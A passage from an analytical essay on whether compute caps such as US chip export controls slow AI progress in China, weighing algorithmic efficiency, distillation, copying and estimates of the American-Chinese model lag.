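| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 57-fold | 4 months |

On any of these estimates, a fourfold shortage of compute delays a given capability by only four to 15 months, so a cap that causes such a shortage would not keep a specific dangerous capability out of reach for longer than that. But the leader benefits from better algorithms too, and will have built a stronger model by the time the follower matches the old one. Better algorithms therefore don't close the gap unless the follower improves faster than the leader.

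### Gains that appear only at large scale

A capped developer may also gain less from the same methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that earlier research had found for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

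The researchers then compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its advantage grew to 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, added another 3.7-fold gain. Everything else added only 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

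At 10^16 operations, the same improvements might raise efficiency only about 20-fold. If we interpolate between the two totals, each tenfold cut in compute reduces the gain by a factor of about 2.3. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then get less than half the leader's efficiency gain from the same published methods.

If this is right, much of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress came from growth in compute, which made a few old inventions more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who keep enlarging the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose the yearly gain over the LSTM entirely.

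But the extrapolation is very long. The largest LSTM in the scaling experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion concerns. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the figure of 352 considerably. It is reasonable to expect some improvements to favour large developers, but the factor of 2.3 is only a rough illustration.

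Progress in data may favour developers with less compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that trained each year's public model design on each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Selecting good text takes skill and labour more than chips, so a capped developer can do much of it. The researchers also suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because large ones can learn from almost anything.

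Separate gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The two gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment multiply to 44-fold, but the best data and the best model together gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from a combination of changes that would have given 21.7-fold if their separate gains had multiplied.

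### What it takes to invent a method

Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, examined how much compute algorithmic research uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta or DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

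He then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict cap. One cap limited total operations to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and another limited hardware to eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half the list. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could perform in three and a half hours at 40% utilisation.

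A hardware cap and an operations cap would block different inventions. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, as did a quarter of the inventions on the list. But ZeRO's inventors used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a hardware cap would have stopped them and an operations cap would not.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The second conclusion looks fairly safe for the kind of research he counted, because Chinese developers have compute equal to millions of H100s, far more than a limit of eight.

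However, his list probably understates how much compute invention takes. It covers only published experiments that worked, and it leaves out most later tests at full scale. The same Epoch AI review quotes an OpenAI researcher who said many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. For example, the advice that the Chinchilla rule replaced was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had based it on models that were too small.

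Barnett's count also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything developers do after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Including these could change the result in either direction. He also notes that researchers with little compute would waste less of it and might look for different kinds of improvement, so a real cap could prevent fewer inventions than his count implies.

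Developing new algorithms also takes more and more compute. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. That exceeds the 757 H100s a Chinese company can now rent in one facility without its supplier needing a licence, but is far less hardware than the largest Chinese companies already own.

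### Copying and distillation

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Once a company publishes a method, or just proves that something is possible, others know what to try. Chip rules don't stop Chinese developers from reading the same papers as everyone else.

Distillation saves compute as well as research effort. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small language model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student, so distillation appears in their figures as a large improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI also notes that the main limit of distillation is that it doesn't let a developer go beyond the best available teacher, so a developer that relied on it completely would always be behind.

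Three comparisons from Epoch AI's data show how much the compute needed for a capability can fall within months. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method but a different scale. The compute figures are estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| American model | Operations | ECI | Chinese model | Operations | ECI | Months later | Reduction in compute |
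|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | 3 | 8-fold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 6 | 11-fold |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 7 | 86-fold |

An eightfold reduction in three months would be about 4,000-fold a year, which is implausible as a general rate. DeepSeek may have had most of its methods before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, or Anthropic may have spent compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure. Grok 4 is an even worse starting point, for the reason MIRI's readers gave about Grok 3. The table is therefore better evidence that large savings are possible than it is of how quickly they arrive.

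It also doesn't show how much of the saving came from distillation. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks distillation partly explains how DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It first estimated their average lag at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two series partly measure the same thing.

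The observed lag is shorter than the gap in compute suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together. With compute growing fourfold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind if it had to find its own algorithms, and about ten months behind if it copied every improvement immediately. The observed lag is shorter than both estimates, so either distillation makes up some of the difference, the equation overstates the importance of compute, or the benchmarks exaggerate the followers' abilities.

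There is some evidence for the last explanation. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be spurious, because private testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Open models appear closer than ever on the widely used Artificial Analysis index, but the newsletter Interconnects suggests this may be because the index has become less representative of the best models.

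Even on a perfect benchmark, the usual definition of open models' lag behind closed ones can mislead, because the lag looks shortest just after the leader has jumped ahead. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) measures the lag from the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index matched GPT-5.4, then 3.4 months old, so this method put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

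The answer also depends on which skill is being compared. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios treats this as a sign of how quickly the lead can shrink, but a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be far behind at breaking into computer systems.

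DeepSeek's chief executive and Tencent's president both describe American chip rules as a serious constraint. But a shortage is a convenient excuse for a company that is behind, and complaints about the rules may be a way of lobbying against them. The prices companies pay are more convincing evidence, because few would offer three times the earlier price for an ageing H200 server if better algorithms had made up for the missing chips.

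### Why the lag doesn't measure the effect of the caps

A forecaster who wants to know what the caps achieved needs to calculate:

effect of the caps = lag with the caps − lag without them

Chinese developers are seven months behind American ones with the caps in place, but nobody can observe how far behind they would be without the caps. If they would otherwise have matched American developers, the caps caused the whole lag. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, because they had less money or started later, the caps had no effect. If they would have been ahead, the caps set them back by more than seven months.

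Comparing AI models from before and after the US chip controls can't settle whether better algorithms replace missing compute. The United States imposed the controls in October 2022, one month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models begins in 2023, so it includes no period without controls.

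No country has China's researchers, budgets and market without the caps, so there is no comparison group for measuring the caps' effect. Comparisons between individual models can't replace one. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, and Alibaba released a Qwen3 model trained with about the same amount. Alibaba's model scored five points higher on the ECI, but this isn't good evidence that the caps made Alibaba more efficient, because OpenAI had commercial reasons not to give away its best work.

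The caps also changed several times, and stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling weakened them throughout the period. The lag therefore reflects caps that only partly worked, and is weak evidence of how large the lag would be under strict enforcement.

Copying makes the lag less sensitive to compute. If a follower waits for each new American model and then spends five months imitating it, its lag will be about five months whether it has 100,000 chips or 300,000, provided it has enough for the imitation. A cap could cut its original research in half without changing the measured gap. The damage would become visible only if the leader stopped releasing models or found a way to prevent copying.

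Benchmarks also measure how good a model is, but not how many people can use it. Two companies can have equal scores even if one can serve 100 million users and the other only a million. Chinese models have low prices, and Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that for many routine tasks cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones. But a low price in the United States for a Chinese open-weight model doesn't show that China has spare capacity, because American hosting companies can run the model on their own uncapped chips.

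### Two readings of a short lag

One reading is that the caps have failed. More than three years after they began, Chinese developers still match American models within months, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Barnett's research suggests they have enough compute to invent new methods, and they can copy most of the methods they don't invent. The slow growth of their training runs also supports this view. DeepSeek-V3, at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and Kimi K2.5, 13 months later, took 5.8 × 10^24. Over roughly the same period, the scores of leading Chinese models rose substantially, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger runs.

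The other reading is that the caps take effect late, or affect something other than the best model. On this view, Chinese training runs have grown slowly because of the shortage. They grew 1.8-fold in 13 months, far below the four- to fivefold annual growth usual for leading models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used 1.5 × 10^25 operations. However, that estimate is speculative, and the model scored lower than Kimi K2.5.

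The size of these runs supports the second reading in one respect. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform all the training operations for Kimi K2.5 in 17 days. China has the equivalent of well over a million H100s, so a cap could hardly have prevented a run of that size. A shortage would first affect things such as the number of experiments, the size of the next model and the capacity to serve customers. These effects would show up in benchmark scores later, if at all.

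Supporters of the second reading can always say that the effect is still to come, though some expected it by 2025. To make the claim testable, they would have to state how large a training run they think Chinese developers will be unable to carry out, and by when. A lag of four to seven months is compatible with both readings, but it rules out the strongest forecasts on each side. The caps have not kept Chinese developers years behind, even though their lack of compute alone would suggest a gap that large, and better algorithms have not yet put a Chinese model in the lead.
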